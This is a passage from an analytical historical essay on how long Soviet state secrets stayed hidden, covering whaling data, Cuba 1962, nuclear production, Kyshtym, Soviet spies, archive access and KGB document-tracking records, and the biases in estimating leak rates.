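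Thousands of people must have known. Sailors saw what they were catching, scientists on board measured it, and officials on shore kept the true figures in secret reports because they needed them to run the industry. Outsiders had some grounds for suspicion, because in the early 1960s humpbacks almost disappeared from the waters around New Zealand and eastern Australia, far faster than the reported catches could explain. But the fleets worked in remote seas and carried no international observers until 1972, so nobody could prove what had happened.

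The secret came out in November 1993, when Alexei Yablokov, an environmental adviser to Yeltsin, told a conference of marine mammal scientists in Texas that the official figures were false. Some biologists who had sailed with the fleets had kept the real records, which researchers have used to reconstruct the catches.

The Soviet Union could have kept the secret for 45 years without unusual discipline or an unusually frightening police force. If 5,000 people knew at any one time, they would have had about a 40% chance of keeping it that long at the leak rate Grimes took from the NSA.

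It also helped that few people were trying to find out. Western intelligence services were much less interested in humpback catches than in missile manuals, for which they would pay well. A retired sailor could have described the catch to his neighbours in Odessa without anyone passing the story on to the whaling authorities. The case shows most clearly that false statistics can last for decades when nobody has the means or the motive to check them.

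### What the Americans missed in Cuba

In the summer of 1962 the Soviet Union secretly sent missiles, aircraft and troops to Cuba. Planners called the operation Anadyr, after a town in the far northeast of Siberia, and gave some units winter clothing so that even the soldiers would not guess where they were going. According to Heitchue (2022), this deception was highly effective until 14 October, when the Americans saw signs of the nuclear missiles. The Soviets had not tried to hide the missile sites from the air.

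The missiles therefore stayed secret for only a few months, but two other facts stayed secret much longer. During the crisis, American analysts thought there were about 10,000 Soviet troops on the island, when there were nearly 42,000. The Soviets had also brought about a hundred nuclear warheads for short-range weapons, including cruise missiles and Luna battlefield rockets that could have been used against an invasion. American aircraft photographed Luna launchers in late October, but the rockets could also carry ordinary explosives, and nobody confirmed that nuclear warheads had arrived.

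Tens of thousands of Soviet soldiers knew they were in Cuba, but few could have said how many were there, and even fewer had anything to do with the warheads. Soviet participants at a conference in Moscow in 1989 put the number of troops at about 42,000. At a conference in Havana in January 1992, General Anatoly Gribkov, who had helped plan the operation, disclosed that the force had been equipped with tactical nuclear weapons. Robert McNamara, the American defense secretary during the crisis, was shocked to hear this from the audience.

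Most of those thirty years provide little evidence of how hard the secret was to penetrate. The last of the warheads left Cuba in December 1962, and after that American intelligence had no urgent reason to look for them. A historian who counts each later year as another successful test of Soviet secrecy will overstate its strength. Soviet secrecy passed the important test in October 1962, when American commanders were planning an invasion and badly needed to know what weapons the defenders had. The Soviets also got the warheads out without the Americans noticing, more than a month after Nikita Khrushchev had agreed to remove the missiles.

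### Warheads and uranium

Bukharin explains in *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70* that the Soviet Union protected its nuclear weapons programme more thoroughly than almost anything else. It built the most sensitive plants in ten closed cities, mostly in the Urals and western Siberia, that did not appear on any map. In public documents, each city went by the name of another town plus a number, such as Arzamas-16.

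Secrecy even affected the choice of site. In 1945 Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, asked to move the first plutonium plant to a lake because cooling towers would have produced clouds of steam. One objection was that the lake could serve as a landmark for foreign aircraft. Kurchatov replied that the area had many similar-looking lakes.

The people involved were hard to hide. By late 1947, more than 20,000 prisoners were working at the plutonium site. The KGB avoided sending prisoners whose sentences would end soon, and moved the builders to remote camps when they had finished. Soldiers who worked on construction signed 25-year secrecy agreements. Residents of the closed cities could not telephone the outside world, and in the 1950s they received a bonus of half a month's salary if they spent their holidays inside the fence.

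Even within a plant, people knew very little about the work as a whole. Uranium had code names such as lead, tar and phosphorus, which varied between plants and changed from time to time. Mikhail Gladyshev, who ran a plutonium workshop, put the product in a box and sent it on without knowing how much plutonium was inside. When he later became chief engineer of the plant, only the director knew the production plan.

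Despite the measures, American intelligence had correctly identified every Soviet centre for producing plutonium and highly enriched uranium, the two materials used in nuclear weapons, by 1965. It had much more trouble estimating how much they made. Enriching uranium means increasing its share of uranium-235, which makes up less than 1% of the natural metal. Most Soviet enrichment plants at first used gaseous diffusion, which takes enormous amounts of electricity. American analysts could estimate a plant's electricity supply from photographs and studies of the power grid, but they did not know how efficiently the plant used it.

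The Soviets then switched to centrifuges, spinning machines that need far less electricity. They opened a pilot plant in 1957 and had a full industrial plant running by 1964. That year an American estimate judged significant production by centrifuge unlikely. Anyone who inferred uranium output from electricity use would have missed much of the new production.

Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer who had worked on centrifuges in the Soviet Union, went home and patented the design in the West. Soviet officials decided not to object, because a complaint might have revealed how much they valued it. According to Nikolai Sinev, a leading Soviet centrifuge designer, they still hid their industrial use of the technology for more than thirty years.

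In 1993 Viktor Mikhailov, Russia's minister of atomic energy, said the Soviet stockpile had peaked at 45,000 warheads in 1986, about 12,000 more than Western analysts had generally believed. He also said Russia had about 1,200 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, roughly twice the usual estimate. His figures came from an official statement, not opened files, and some later independent estimates put the peak nearer 40,000. Still, the errors in the Western estimates are what one would expect if outsiders could see the buildings but not the accounts.

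### How much outsiders already knew

People who believe that large secrets get out can reply that outsiders knew part of each of these secrets while the Soviet Union was still keeping it.

| Secret | What outsiders knew or suspected | What they missed |
|---|---|---|
| Biopreparat | The army probably had a germ weapons programme | A second programme behind civilian institutes, its size and much of its work |
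| Whaling | Humpbacks were disappearing too fast | About 179,000 unreported whales |
| Cuba | Medium-range missiles, about 10,000 troops and some Luna launchers | About 32,000 more troops and the tactical warheads |
| Nuclear materials and warheads | All the main production centres by 1965 | The centrifuges, much of the uranium and thousands of warheads |

On this evidence, Soviet secrecy protected scale and content better than existence. This may be because one visit can show a spy that a factory makes weapons, and a satellite can photograph it in one pass, but estimating its output takes years of measurements or access to its records. A large radar station near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, shows the same pattern. Everard writes in *Arms Control Discourse* that American analysts located it in July 1983, while the Soviets were still building it. The two governments then argued about what it was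 for.

The reply is sound up to a point, but it runs into Pozen's problem of specification. Outsiders had long suspected germ weapons of some kind, yet Biopreparat's existence as a weapons programme stayed secret until 1989. The same is true of the tactical warheads in Cuba, since knowing that the Soviets had nuclear weapons somewhere on the island would have been little help to an American general planning a landing.

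The centrifuges do not fit the pattern, because Western engineers could read about the design in Zippe's patents while their governments did not know about the Soviet industrial plant that used it. Bukharin also suspects that the CIA in the 1960s did not know about several institutes and factories that made non-nuclear parts for warheads, because those buildings looked like any others. A programme's existence seems to have been hard to hide when it needed something large and distinctive, such as a reactor or a missile field, but Biopreparat's institutes and Katz's imaginary factories did not need anything like that.

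Another reason to be careful with the reply is that outsiders are much less likely to discover a programme they never suspected than to discover that they had the wrong figure for one they were already watching. Even if the Soviet Union had hidden the existence of its programmes as well as it hid their scale, the record would contain more cases where outsiders knew about a programme but not its scale. Survivorship bias could therefore partly explain the pattern in the table.

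### Why these cases give no rate

All four secrets are on the list because they lasted a long time. Estimating a leak rate from them would give a figure that is too low, the opposite of Grimes's mistake.

A historian can learn little about how often a state's secrets get out from the few that lasted for decades. If each secret in a very leaky state had a 10% chance of getting out each year, only about 0.9% would last 45 years, as the whaling figures did. But if the state started with 1,000 secrets, about nine would last that long, enough for an impressive book. The Soviet government, with thousands of top secret decrees from the 1930s alone, certainly had enough secrets for a few to last that long by luck.

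A much more secretive state, in which each secret had a 1% chance of leaking per year, would also produce such cases. About 64% of its secrets would last 45 years. Biopreparat, the whales, the weapons in Cuba and the uranium could have come from either kind of state. They do show that a secret known to thousands of people can stay hidden for more than a few years.

All four secrets also came out eventually, so they are not quite the kind this view is about. Pasechnik and Alibek left the country. Yablokov, Gribkov and Mikhailov chose to speak after the political system had changed, and the biologists and pathologists had kept evidence they could easily have destroyed. Where nobody made such a choice, the secret may still be missing from the record. To estimate how often secrets are kept, a historian would have to pick them without knowing how they ended, for example by taking every weapons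 programme in one year's top secret decrees, and then find out when, if ever, a foreign government learned of each one.

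## The view that many leaks are themselves kept secret

It is often hard to find out when a foreign government learned a Soviet secret, because that government had good reason not to say. If the CIA had announced the range of a new missile, the KGB would have asked which engineers could have leaked it. The agency might have lost its source, and he might have been killed. On this view, the public record makes closed states look better at keeping secrets than they were.

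President Kennedy told CIA staff in November 1961, "Your successes are unheralded--your failures are trumpeted" (*Remarks Upon Presenting an Award to Allen W. Dulles*, Kennedy, 1961). He was consoling an agency that had botched an invasion of Cuba seven months earlier, so he had a motive to flatter it. But Vasiliy Mitrokhin, a KGB archivist who had come to hate his service and secretly copied its files, made a similar point about Soviet spies. He used a Russian proverb, quoted in *The Soviet intelligence illegals program in the face of counterintelligence pressure* (Riehle, 2026): "Good fame sits behind the stove, while bad fame runs around the world". According to Bergien, the scholars who made intelligence history an academic field in the 1980s called intelligence the "missing dimension" of Cold War history.

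When a government keeps quiet about another state's secrets, it is usually to protect its sources. Carnegie and Carson (2019), in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, argue that governments often want to reveal that another state is breaking international rules, but hold back because they might expose how they found out. In an earlier presentation, Carnegie and Carson (2014) gave a second reason. A government may do better to say nothing if it discovers that a rival is secretly building nuclear weapons and thinks publicity will not stop the rival. If the government publishes the evidence, other countries may conclude that the rules are failing and start programmes of their own.

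### The explosion at Kyshtym

On 29 September 1957 a tank of radioactive waste exploded at the Soviet Union's first plutonium plant, near Kyshtym in the Urals. A week later the authorities began to evacuate about 10,000 people without telling them why.

The CIA heard about an accident within eight months. On 23 May 1958 it circulated a report that Soviet employees and visitors at the Brussels World's Fair had independently described an accidental atomic explosion in Chelyabinsk province. They said people throughout the Soviet Union knew about it. The NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request*, a file from the American nuclear safety regulator, reproduces this and several later reports. One source described food shops closing in a nearby town while a few leading citizens wore radiation counters that others could not get. Another said the authorities had resettled people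 from contaminated places. By February 1961 the agency had a report that named Kyshtym and described villages the authorities had burned down.

The sources disagreed about when the explosion happened, and none knew its cause. The source who named Kyshtym dated it to March 1958 and could not say whether it was nuclear or chemical. Two reports from December 1961 described a huge explosion in 1960 or 1961 that covered leaves with red dust.

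The public had heard rumours too. *Kyshtym disaster* (2020), an encyclopedia article, mentions vague Western press reports in April 1958 and a more detailed one in a Viennese newspaper in March 1959. But the accident attracted little attention until November 1976, when Zhores Medvedev, a Soviet biochemist living in England, wrote in *New Scientist* that buried nuclear waste had overheated and exploded, killing hundreds of people.

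The next month, CIA photo analysts reported finding no nuclear waste site near Blagoveshchensk, the town where an American government summary of Medvedev's account placed the accident. The agency had named Kyshtym in its own report almost sixteen years earlier.

The American campaign group Critical Mass asked the CIA for its files under the Freedom of Information Act. In November 1977 the agency released 14 items, three of them press reports, and withheld 15 others. It justified each refusal partly by an exemption for intelligence sources and methods. Twelve of the withheld documents dated from 1958 to 1963, so the CIA had collected a good deal more in those years than it released. NZPA's *C.I.A. accused of hiding news of Soviet N-disaster* reported that Critical Mass accused the agency of hiding what it knew for nearly twenty years.

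The CIA had concerns besides protecting its sources. In October 1978 its outside advisers suggested publishing an unclassified account of the Kyshtym accident to correct exaggerated press stories. *The Kyshtym Nuclear Accident* (1978), an internal CIA memo, advised the director against it. Americans were then arguing about nuclear power and waste storage, and officials feared that the agency would get "caught in the middle". They also rejected Medvedev's explanation of the accident, calling an explosion in a waste store "scientifically incredible".

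Medvedev was right about the cause. In June 1989 Boris Nikipelov, a Soviet deputy minister, confirmed that a waste tank had exploded and contaminated a strip of land 105 kilometres long. The Soviet news agency Tass said the government had kept the accident secret because the plant was military, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Acknowledge 1957 Accident*. *Soviet nuclear disasters* (2019) recounts that Soviet files made available after 1991 confirmed that Medvedev had been much closer to the truth than the American scientists who dismissed him.

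This case strongly supports the view that many leaks stay hidden. The CIA learned of the accident after eight months, but most of the public didn't learn of it for nineteen years. A historian who dated the leak to Medvedev's article would overestimate how long the secret lasted by a factor of almost thirty.

But the CIA knew less than some accounts suggest. The historian Thomas Rabl writes on the Environment & Society Portal that informants and spy planes had given the agency a clear picture by 1960, and that it kept quiet to protect the American nuclear industry. The released reports do not show that the agency had such a clear picture, although the withheld ones might. The 1978 memo shows that nuclear politics influenced the agency, but only in that year. The accident's existence leaked quickly and some information about its scale followed, but its cause remained unclear to American officials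 even after Medvedev had explained it.

Critical Mass also knew what to ask for only because Medvedev had described the accident. If no émigré had written about it, the reports could have stayed in the CIA's files indefinitely, and historians reading the Soviet archives in the 1990s might have concluded that the accident had been a well-kept secret.

### How spies enter the record

Historians usually learn about a spy because something went wrong or someone decided to talk. Penkovsky and Tolkachev are famous partly because the KGB caught them. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who worked for Britain, is famous partly because he escaped. Sometimes a service publishes an agent's story once he is safe or dead. An agent who spied for twenty years and then retired quietly may appear only in the files of the service that ran him.

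One betrayal can expose many leakers at once. The CIA officer Aldrich Ames later told investigators that in June 1985 he gave the KGB the identities of "virtually all Soviet agents" of Western services known to him (Smithsonian Magazine, 2015). If Ames had stayed loyal, historians might never have heard of some of those agents. The Soviet Union would then appear to have leaked less in the 1980s, even though more of its secrets would have reached the CIA.

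American investigators have had the same difficulty with leaks from their own side. In 2003 they were still looking for another American who might have betrayed agents in Moscow in the 1980s, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Letup in Search for ‘the 4th Man’*. They had no name, and their only evidence was arrests that they could not otherwise explain.

Riehle's study of 62 Soviet "illegals" shows how uneven the record is. Illegals were intelligence officers or agents who lived abroad, usually under false identities, with no visible connection to the Soviet government. The best known is William Fisher, who called himself Rudolf Abel when the FBI arrested him in 1957 after nine years in the United States. His American lawyer wrote a book about him, and the KGB turned him into a hero, although according to Mitrokhin he had achieved very little.

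A GRU officer codenamed "Colonel Jane" spent eighteen years in the United States, twice as long as Fisher, and went home around 1958 without being caught. Her superiors thought highly of her. She appears in Riehle's study only because another illegal, whom she had tutored on American life, later described meeting her, and historians still do not know her name. Mitrokhin had no access to the GRU's files on its illegals, so Riehle relies mostly on declassified American and Canadian files for information about them. His study therefore probably omits any GRU illegal whom neither country noticed.

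### A spy at Los Alamos

A state that discovers it has lost a secret may also hide the leak. The United States hid the one by Oscar Seborer, an army technician who worked from 1944 to 1946 at Los Alamos, the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. More than seventy years later, Klehr and Haynes (2019) identified him as a Soviet spy in *Project SOLO and the Seborers*.

Oscar Seborer left the United States in 1951 with his brother Stuart, Stuart's wife and her mother, and all four secretly crossed into the Soviet bloc the next year. The FBI knew that the brothers had communist associates but did not suspect them of espionage. In November 1954, an informant, Jack Childs, heard a Canadian communist ask Isidore Needleman, a lawyer who worked for the American Communist Party, how to spell "Seborer". Childs spent the next year getting the story from Needleman, who eventually wrote four names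 on a piece of paper, added beside Oscar's that he had "handed over to them the formula for the 'A' bomb", and burned the paper.

The FBI could not investigate freely because Childs and his brother Morris were its best sources inside the party. If agents had begun questioning the Seborers' friends, Needleman might have guessed who had talked. The agents found a pretext for their inquiries in an old letter from a relative who had asked the State Department about the missing family. The Seborer brothers were already out of reach, and the bureau kept its suspicions secret.

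In 2011 the FBI released tens of thousands of pages about the Childs operation, including a few dozen scattered pages on the Seborers. Klehr and Haynes matched the pages on the Seborers to notes from KGB archives about a Los Alamos source codenamed "Godsend". The public had known of two Soviet spies at the laboratory until 1995, when the American government released decrypted Soviet cables that exposed a third. Seborer was the fourth, so the number of publicly known spies had doubled in 24 years even though nothing about the laboratory's wartime security had changed.

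Even now, nobody outside the intelligence services knows what Seborer gave away. A KGB message from 1947 describes his group as hardly used, yet the Soviet government decorated him in 1964. The FBI has released almost nothing from its files on the brothers after 1956.

Files and memoirs can also contain spies who never existed. In the early 1990s, KGB officers wrote about a Los Alamos source called "Perseus", whom Soviet intelligence had invented to protect Theodore Hall, a real spy who was still alive. Before Seborer's exposure, a historian who believed the officers would have counted the right number of spies, but only by including an invented one.

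### The 100 secrets with the error reversed

Of the 100 imaginary secrets, 40 leaked and 60 were kept. If intelligence services disclose only 10 of the leaks and archivists release 45 of the kept secrets, observers will see a leak rate of about 18% (10 of 55) instead of the true 40%. This reverses the error, making the state look better at keeping secrets than it is. The error grows as archivists release more of the kept secrets.

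| What reaches the record | Leaks, out of 40 | Kept secrets, out of 60 | Leak rate in the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaks more often | 25 | 20 | 56% |
| Both equally often | 20 | 30 | 40% |
| Kept secrets more often | 10 | 45 | 18% |

The true rate is 40% in every row. In the last row the public learns of a quarter of the leaks (*a* = 0.25) and three quarters of the kept secrets (*b* = 0.75).

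With *L* leaks and *K* kept secrets in total, the correction is

*L* / *K* = (leaks in the record / kept secrets in the record) × (*b* / *a*).

Here *b* / *a* is 3, so the 10 leaks for every 45 kept secrets become 30 for every 45, the same ratio as 40 to 60. The historian needs to know only *b* / *a*, how many times likelier a kept secret was to reach the record than a leaked one, and not *a* and *b* separately. But the record alone does not provide that ratio either.

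The error grows if historians also mistake hidden leaks for kept secrets. Suppose archivists release the closed state's files on 22 of the 30 leaks that foreign services never disclosed, about the same share as they release for the secrets that held. Historians would see 10 leaks among 77 known secrets, or 13%. If the foreign services then opened their files on those 22, the figure would rise to 32 out of 77, or 42%, close to the true rate.

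### How much silence can hide

Someone who believes in hidden leaks can suppose any number of them, just as someone who believes in perfectly kept secrets can suppose any number of those. An intelligence service that has learned nothing also stays silent, so silence is poor evidence that a service has learned a state's secrets.

Governments also publicise intelligence when it suits them. During the Cuban missile crisis, American officials showed the United Nations aerial photographs of the missile sites but did not mention the information they had from Penkovsky, as War on the Rocks points out. The public learned that the secret had leaked, but not everything about how it had leaked. Good Authority's *The Trump administration is revealing U.S. intelligence operations* gives later examples, including American accusations about Russian nuclear tests. A government that wants others to believe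 such an accusation may have to reveal how it knows. In their 2014 scheme, Carnegie and Carson predict silence only when publicity will not stop the offender and other states are likely to respond by breaking the rules themselves, which excludes most situations.

Declassification has narrowed the gap further, but slowly. *JFK wanted to splinter CIA ‘into a thousand pieces.’ Why didn't he?* (Kornbluh, 2025) describes a June 1961 memo in which a White House adviser told Kennedy that the CIA had almost as many people under official cover overseas as the State Department. The American National Archives released an uncensored copy in March 2025, nearly 64 years later. Historians should therefore expect to know a larger share of the leaks from the 1950s than from the 1980s, and very few recent ones.

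Opened intelligence files also show what governments did not know, which puts some limit on how many hidden leaks there could have been. In 1964, American analysts judged in a secret estimate for their own government that the Soviets were unlikely to be enriching much uranium by centrifuge. They had no obvious reason to pretend not to know about the centrifuges. A small group could have had a better source and kept it from the analysts, but a historian would need evidence of that source before counting the centrifuge work as a leaked secret.

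### What a rival knows and what a forecaster can know

The chance that outsiders will learn a secret depends on who the outsiders are. A government planning a covert programme mainly wants to know how soon a rival's intelligence service will find it, and by that measure the Kyshtym secret lasted eight months. For a forecaster without access to classified information who wants to know how soon he could hear of such a programme himself, nineteen years is closer to the right figure. If he uses public disclosures to estimate what rival services know, he will tend to date their discoveries too late and miss some altogether.

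He can't correct for this by assuming that the services know everything, because they may have missed the programme or misunderstood what they heard. In 1978 the CIA had twenty years of secret reports about Kyshtym, but its officials thought a waste explosion was impossible. Someone who had read Medvedev's article and believed it would have been right about the cause.

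## How complete the record opened after 1991 is

The three views disagree first about what the Soviet collapse revealed. People who think large secrets get out can point out that historians have read Soviet files since the early 1990s and found few huge programmes that the West had never suspected. People who think the best-kept secrets are missing from the record will answer that nobody has released the files on those. People who believe in hidden leaks will say that even a complete Soviet archive would be only half the evidence without the Western files.

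How much we can conclude from the lack of surprises depends on how many files historians can read and which ones. Suppose the Soviet Union kept ten very large secrets that the West never learned, and each had an independent one-in-five chance of turning up in an open file. Historians would expect to find two, and the chance of finding none would be 0.8^10, or about 11%. But if officials have kept every file on such secrets closed, historians will find none, however many there were.

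### What opened

In 1992, Boris Yeltsin let three of his lawyers read the minutes of the Politburo, the Communist Party's highest body, to help them argue for outlawing the party. Foreign Policy's *The Blank Spots* (2011) lists some of what his government published that year. The documents included proof that Stalin ordered the killing of 22,000 Polish nationals at Katyn in 1940. Others described how soldiers put down a workers' protest at Novocherkassk in 1962, and how Soviet leaders hid the truth about a Korean airliner that a Soviet fighter shot down in 1983.

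Yeltsin had a case to win, and these files discredited the party. He had no similar reason to publish files on missile design, so the published files are not a neutral sample. Some of the files also added detail to stories that outsiders already knew in outline. German troops had found the graves at Katyn in 1943, and the world knew in 1983 that a Soviet fighter had destroyed the airliner.

Historians learned more about everyday secrecy from the ordinary files of ministries, party offices and labour camps, such as the 32,415 government decrees that surprised R. W. Davies. The Hoover Institution at Stanford University acquired large collections on microfilm, which Moscow can't take back. Releases continued well into Vladimir Putin's rule. The Wilson Center's *The Final Years of the USSR* reports that by 2020 important collections on the last Soviet years had become available, although declassification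 was slow and uneven.

### What burned

Soviet offices routinely burned documents. Officials were supposed to destroy a file once it had no further use and no historical value, and nobody knows what share they burned. For comparison, the US National Archives keeps only 1–3% of federal documents and about 20% of the FBI's (Harrison 2013, *Accounting for Secrets*).

The losses include the records that would be most useful for counting secrets. Every office kept bound ledgers of the secret papers it sent and received. By January 1953 the secretariat of the Gulag, the labour-camp administration, had accumulated 358 ledgers, totalling about 70,000 pages and mostly from the previous two years. None of them reached the archive. In the Lithuanian KGB's files, Harrison found about two ledgers for each year up to 1983, then 249 for 1984 and 1985 together. Most likely, the KGB filled large numbers of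 ledgers every year and burned nearly all of them after a fixed period, but for some reason did not burn those from 1984 and 1985.

Officials destroyed more records when communist rule ended. After the Berlin Wall fell, Soviet officials in Eastern Europe destroyed enormous quantities of secret files, and few Lithuanian KGB records survive from after 1985. The Moscow Times (2018) reported that Russian officials received an instruction in 2014, for internal use only, to destroy Gulag prisoners' registration records once the former prisoners turned 80.

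Some secrets may never have had a proper file. Harrison's *Secrecy and the Soviet State* reports that by the 1980s not even the top Soviet leaders knew what the country really spent on defence. Mikhail Gorbachev could not have told foreign governments the true figure because nobody could find it, although military insiders said that four men knew it. Either way, officials passed summary figures from hand to hand and could not send them to a typing pool, so even an open archive might not contain the true figure.

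### What Russia kept closed and what it has closed again

A 1993 Russian law forbade officials to restrict access to documents about Soviet repression, but it left the declassification of many other party and state papers to a commission. When the government set up the commission in 1995, it appointed officials from the security services and the military but no archivists, according to Euromaidan Press' *Prisoners of state secrecy*. The KGB's archives went to its successor, the FSB, and are still closed to historians. Because the KGB hunted foreign spies, its files are among the most likely to record real leaks.

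Historians have also had trouble finding out what they were missing. Some told Meduza (2016) that certain archives did not let them read the inventories, so staff chose which documents to bring them. *Russian Authorities Seal Stalin-Era NKVD Archives* (The Moscow Times, 2019) reported that the FSB had refused to name the members of Stalin's three-man panels, which sentenced people to death without trial. At least two Moscow courts upheld the refusal.

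Since 2025 the Russian government has restricted files that were already open. On 20 March 2025 Rosarkhiv, the federal archive agency, adopted a procedure for restricting documents that are not secret but could create a "potential threat" to Russian interests. The president's office told an amateur researcher, Vladimir Redekop, that about 4.5 million open files contained "sensitive information", according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *In the dark* (2025). By that autumn some archives were showing the case files of Stalin's victims only to relatives, although the law lets anyone read them after 75 years.

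Redekop sued, and Russia's Supreme Court (2026) rejected his case in February. The agency's representative told the judge that the agency needed the power because of unprecedented pressure from unfriendly states. In May the Supreme Court's appeal panel (2026) upheld the decision. Its ruling mentions a list of the kinds of information that archives must restrict, but the list is marked "for official use", so researchers can't consult it.

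In practice the restrictions have been uneven. Redekop received copies of the papers he wanted in March 2026, after the agency decided there was no reason to restrict them. The Sverdlovsk archive, which had turned researchers away since September 2025, was giving them files again by January (NeMoskva, 2026). Other sources have disappeared. The Russian news site Vyorstka, in *"A Vile Time"* (2026), counted 11 museums and memorials to Soviet repression that had closed, changed their purpose or been mothballed since early 2022. Moscow officials have not said where they are keeping the collection of the city's Gulag museum.

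Most of these files concern the victims of repression, not weapons. They still matter for the study of leaks because many victims confessed to spying, and historians need the case files to judge whether any of them had spied. The new rules also select files by how sensitive they are. If officials apply the rules as written, the most serious secrets that were kept will be the least likely to enter the open record.

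In November 2026 Hungary's new government put the secret services' digitised files from 1945 to 1990 online for citizens, along with the names of about 60,000 people who had worked with the secret police, according to The Moscow Times' *Hungary's New Authorities Decide to Open Soviet-Era Secret Service Archives* (2026).

### How an office kept track of a secret

Harrison has studied the paperwork that Soviet offices produced to keep track of their classified documents. This evidence does not depend on anyone releasing a famous secret. He used the files of the Gulag, of the party's control commission and of the KGB in Soviet Lithuania. Lithuania kept many KGB files when it became independent, and by 2011 the Hoover Institution had more than a million pages of them on microfilm.

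The KGB began tracking a document when it was typed. In February 1965, for example, the Lithuanian KGB sent Moscow a report on how people had reacted to Nikita Khrushchev's fall from power. The back of the last page gives the number of copies (two), where each one went, the officer responsible, the typist's name and the date of typing. The sender then entered the document in a ledger of outgoing papers, and the recipient entered it in a ledger of incoming ones. If a packet arrived with a page missing, the person who had signed for it would call in colleagues to swear a joint statement, so that nobody could blame him later.

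On the first of each month, important offices counted their secret papers. At least two officials had to sign the result and share the consequences if it was wrong. The offices also made a full count whenever a new person took over. When one section of the Lithuanian KGB changed hands in June 1965, the handover list included 2,600 pages of ledgers but only 1,400 pages of documents in files. Eventually a document either went to the archive or was burned, in which case two or more officers signed a certificate that they had burned it.

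The ledgers, counts and certificates were secret too, so officials had to track them in the same way. In 1973 about 1.3 million secret and top secret items passed in or out of the Lithuanian KGB's offices, roughly 1,000 for each employee. About a third of its surviving management files from 1954 to 1982 deal with tracking secrets. Harrison's closest American benchmark is about 3%, the share of related staff costs that three federal departments spent on protecting classified information in 2010.

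### Lost papers

This system produced a file whenever someone noticed that a paper was missing. In 1973 a police lieutenant went drinking in a Vilnius bar and lost papers that gave an informer's code name, real name, address and contacts with the police. He did not report the loss, but it was discovered in less than a month. Officials argued about whether the papers were a state secret, whose loss was always a crime, or only an administrative secret. Local officials wanted the more serious charge, but Moscow overruled them. The lieutenant lost his job but was not prosecuted.

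Another case began in 1944, when Stalin's war cabinet telegraphed a secret instruction to a factory manager. The manager was away, so the town's party secretary took charge of the telegram. Five years later someone asked where it was. The party secretary said he had handed it over without getting a receipt. The manager, by then a junior minister, swore he had never received it. The investigation took two more years and reached Stalin's chief of staff, but could not establish who was to blame.

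Auditors also wrote up carelessness that had not led to any known loss. *Why Secrets?* (Harrison 2004) describes a 1944 Gulag inspection that found secret files left on desks after work and others in a cupboard that prisoners could open. In 1939 the head of the Gulag discovered that camps were revealing their locations by ordering magazines to their real addresses.

Even published statistics could reveal a secret. Harrison recounts in *Secrecy* that in the spring of 1937 the ministry for heavy industry published the output of its civilian products, while the state planners published the output of heavy industry as a whole. Anyone with both figures could subtract one from the other to get the value of arms production.

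Soviet inspectors who found files left on a desk wrote a report whether or not a spy had read them. Many leaks stay hidden because the KGB never caught anyone and nobody in London or Washington admitted anything, but the inspectors' reports did not depend on either. The reports also include minor failures by obscure people.

### Why lost papers do not give a leak rate

Officials had good reason to hide a loss. Nearly all the monthly counts reported nothing missing, and Harrison found that officials rarely admitted to losing even one document in a thousand or ten thousand. Losing one in ten thousand of the items that moved through the Lithuanian KGB in 1973 would have meant about 130 losses that year. The staff may really have been that careful, since hiding a loss required at least two people to lie, but both would have been in trouble if they told the truth.

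People who had lost a document often said they had burned it and forgotten to fill in the certificate, because breaking a procedure was a lesser offence than losing a state secret. False certificates could hide more serious breaches than a loss. In 1949 investigators at Gosplan, the state planning agency, found that 33 documents listed as destroyed were intact in the home of an official from its secret department.

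Harrison thinks most officials obeyed the rules most of the time, and that bad habits spread through particular offices until an inspection stopped them. That seems plausible, but it also means a historian's impression will depend on which files survive. An office that looks faultless in a run of monthly counts might look hopeless in an inspector's report. Harrison says that he or others found most of the evidence in *Secrecy* by accident while researching something else, so it is a good set of examples but can't be used to calculate a rate.

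Politics affected the investigations too. Stalin had already lost confidence in Gosplan's chief, Nikolai Voznesensky, when the loss of the papers came to light. The loss became a charge against him, and he was executed with many of his subordinates. Similar papers were missing from other offices whose heads survived.

Accusations of spying are much less reliable. The secret police executed roughly 8,000 people in the Leningrad district between August and October 1937, about 15% of whom faced espionage charges. Harrison applies that share to the 681,692 executions recorded nationally in 1937 and 1938 and gets about 100,000 alleged spies. He treats this as an upper limit because Leningrad had an unusual number of defence plants. Many such charges were trivial or invented, so a historian who counted each one as a leak would greatly overstate the number of leaks.

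Even papers that were really lost did not necessarily reach a rival. The informer's papers from Vilnius may have ended up in a bin or with someone the informer had betrayed, and nothing suggests that they reached the CIA. If one lost paper in a hundred reached a foreign intelligence service, 130 losses a year would mean about one leak a year, but nobody knows whether one in a hundred is even roughly right.

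The most damaging leaks might not have involved a missing paper. Adolf Tolkachev photographed documents and returned them, so a monthly count would have found nothing missing. The borrowing records were a greater danger to him because they showed how many documents he had signed out, so the CIA made him a false library card with fewer entries. Harrison's files are therefore good evidence of how carefully people handled paper, but little evidence of how often someone chose to betray a secret.

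### Clearances in Lithuania and the United States

Harrison makes one comparison relevant to whether closed states leak less than open ones, between the numbers of people allowed to see secrets in each.

| | Soviet Lithuania | United States |
|---|---|---|
| People with clearance | About 27,000 (1979) | 4.8 million (2011) |
| Share of the population | 0.8% | 1.5% |
| Applications that officials refused | About 7% (1973 and 1981) | Probably well below 5% (2011) |

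The Lithuanian total is partly an estimate. About 14,000 people had clearance for top secret papers in 1979, and Harrison used the proportions from 1973 to estimate how many more had lower clearance. The American refusal rate ranged from zero at some agencies to 8% at the National Security Agency.

The Soviet figure of about half as many people per head who could give something away does not by itself show that the Soviet side was safer. It comes from a small border republic during the Cold War, while the American figure covers the whole country three decades later, after the attacks of 11 September 2001 had led agencies to share more information. The Soviet Union also classified a lot of routine business that Americans could read about in a newspaper, so a Soviet clearance and an American one did not give access to the same kind of thing.

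More importantly, the number of people with clearance measures only how many could leak, not how likely each was to do it (*p* in Grimes's formula). If each cleared Lithuanian was twice as likely to leak as each cleared American, the advantage would disappear. Grimes's estimates of *p* varied by far more than twofold within the United States alone.

Counting known leaks would not show whether the United States or the Soviet Union kept secrets better, because American leaks were more likely to become public. Suppose each country lost 40 secrets, and the public learned of 30 of the American losses and 15 of the Soviet ones. The United States would appear to have lost twice as many secrets, although both countries lost the same number.

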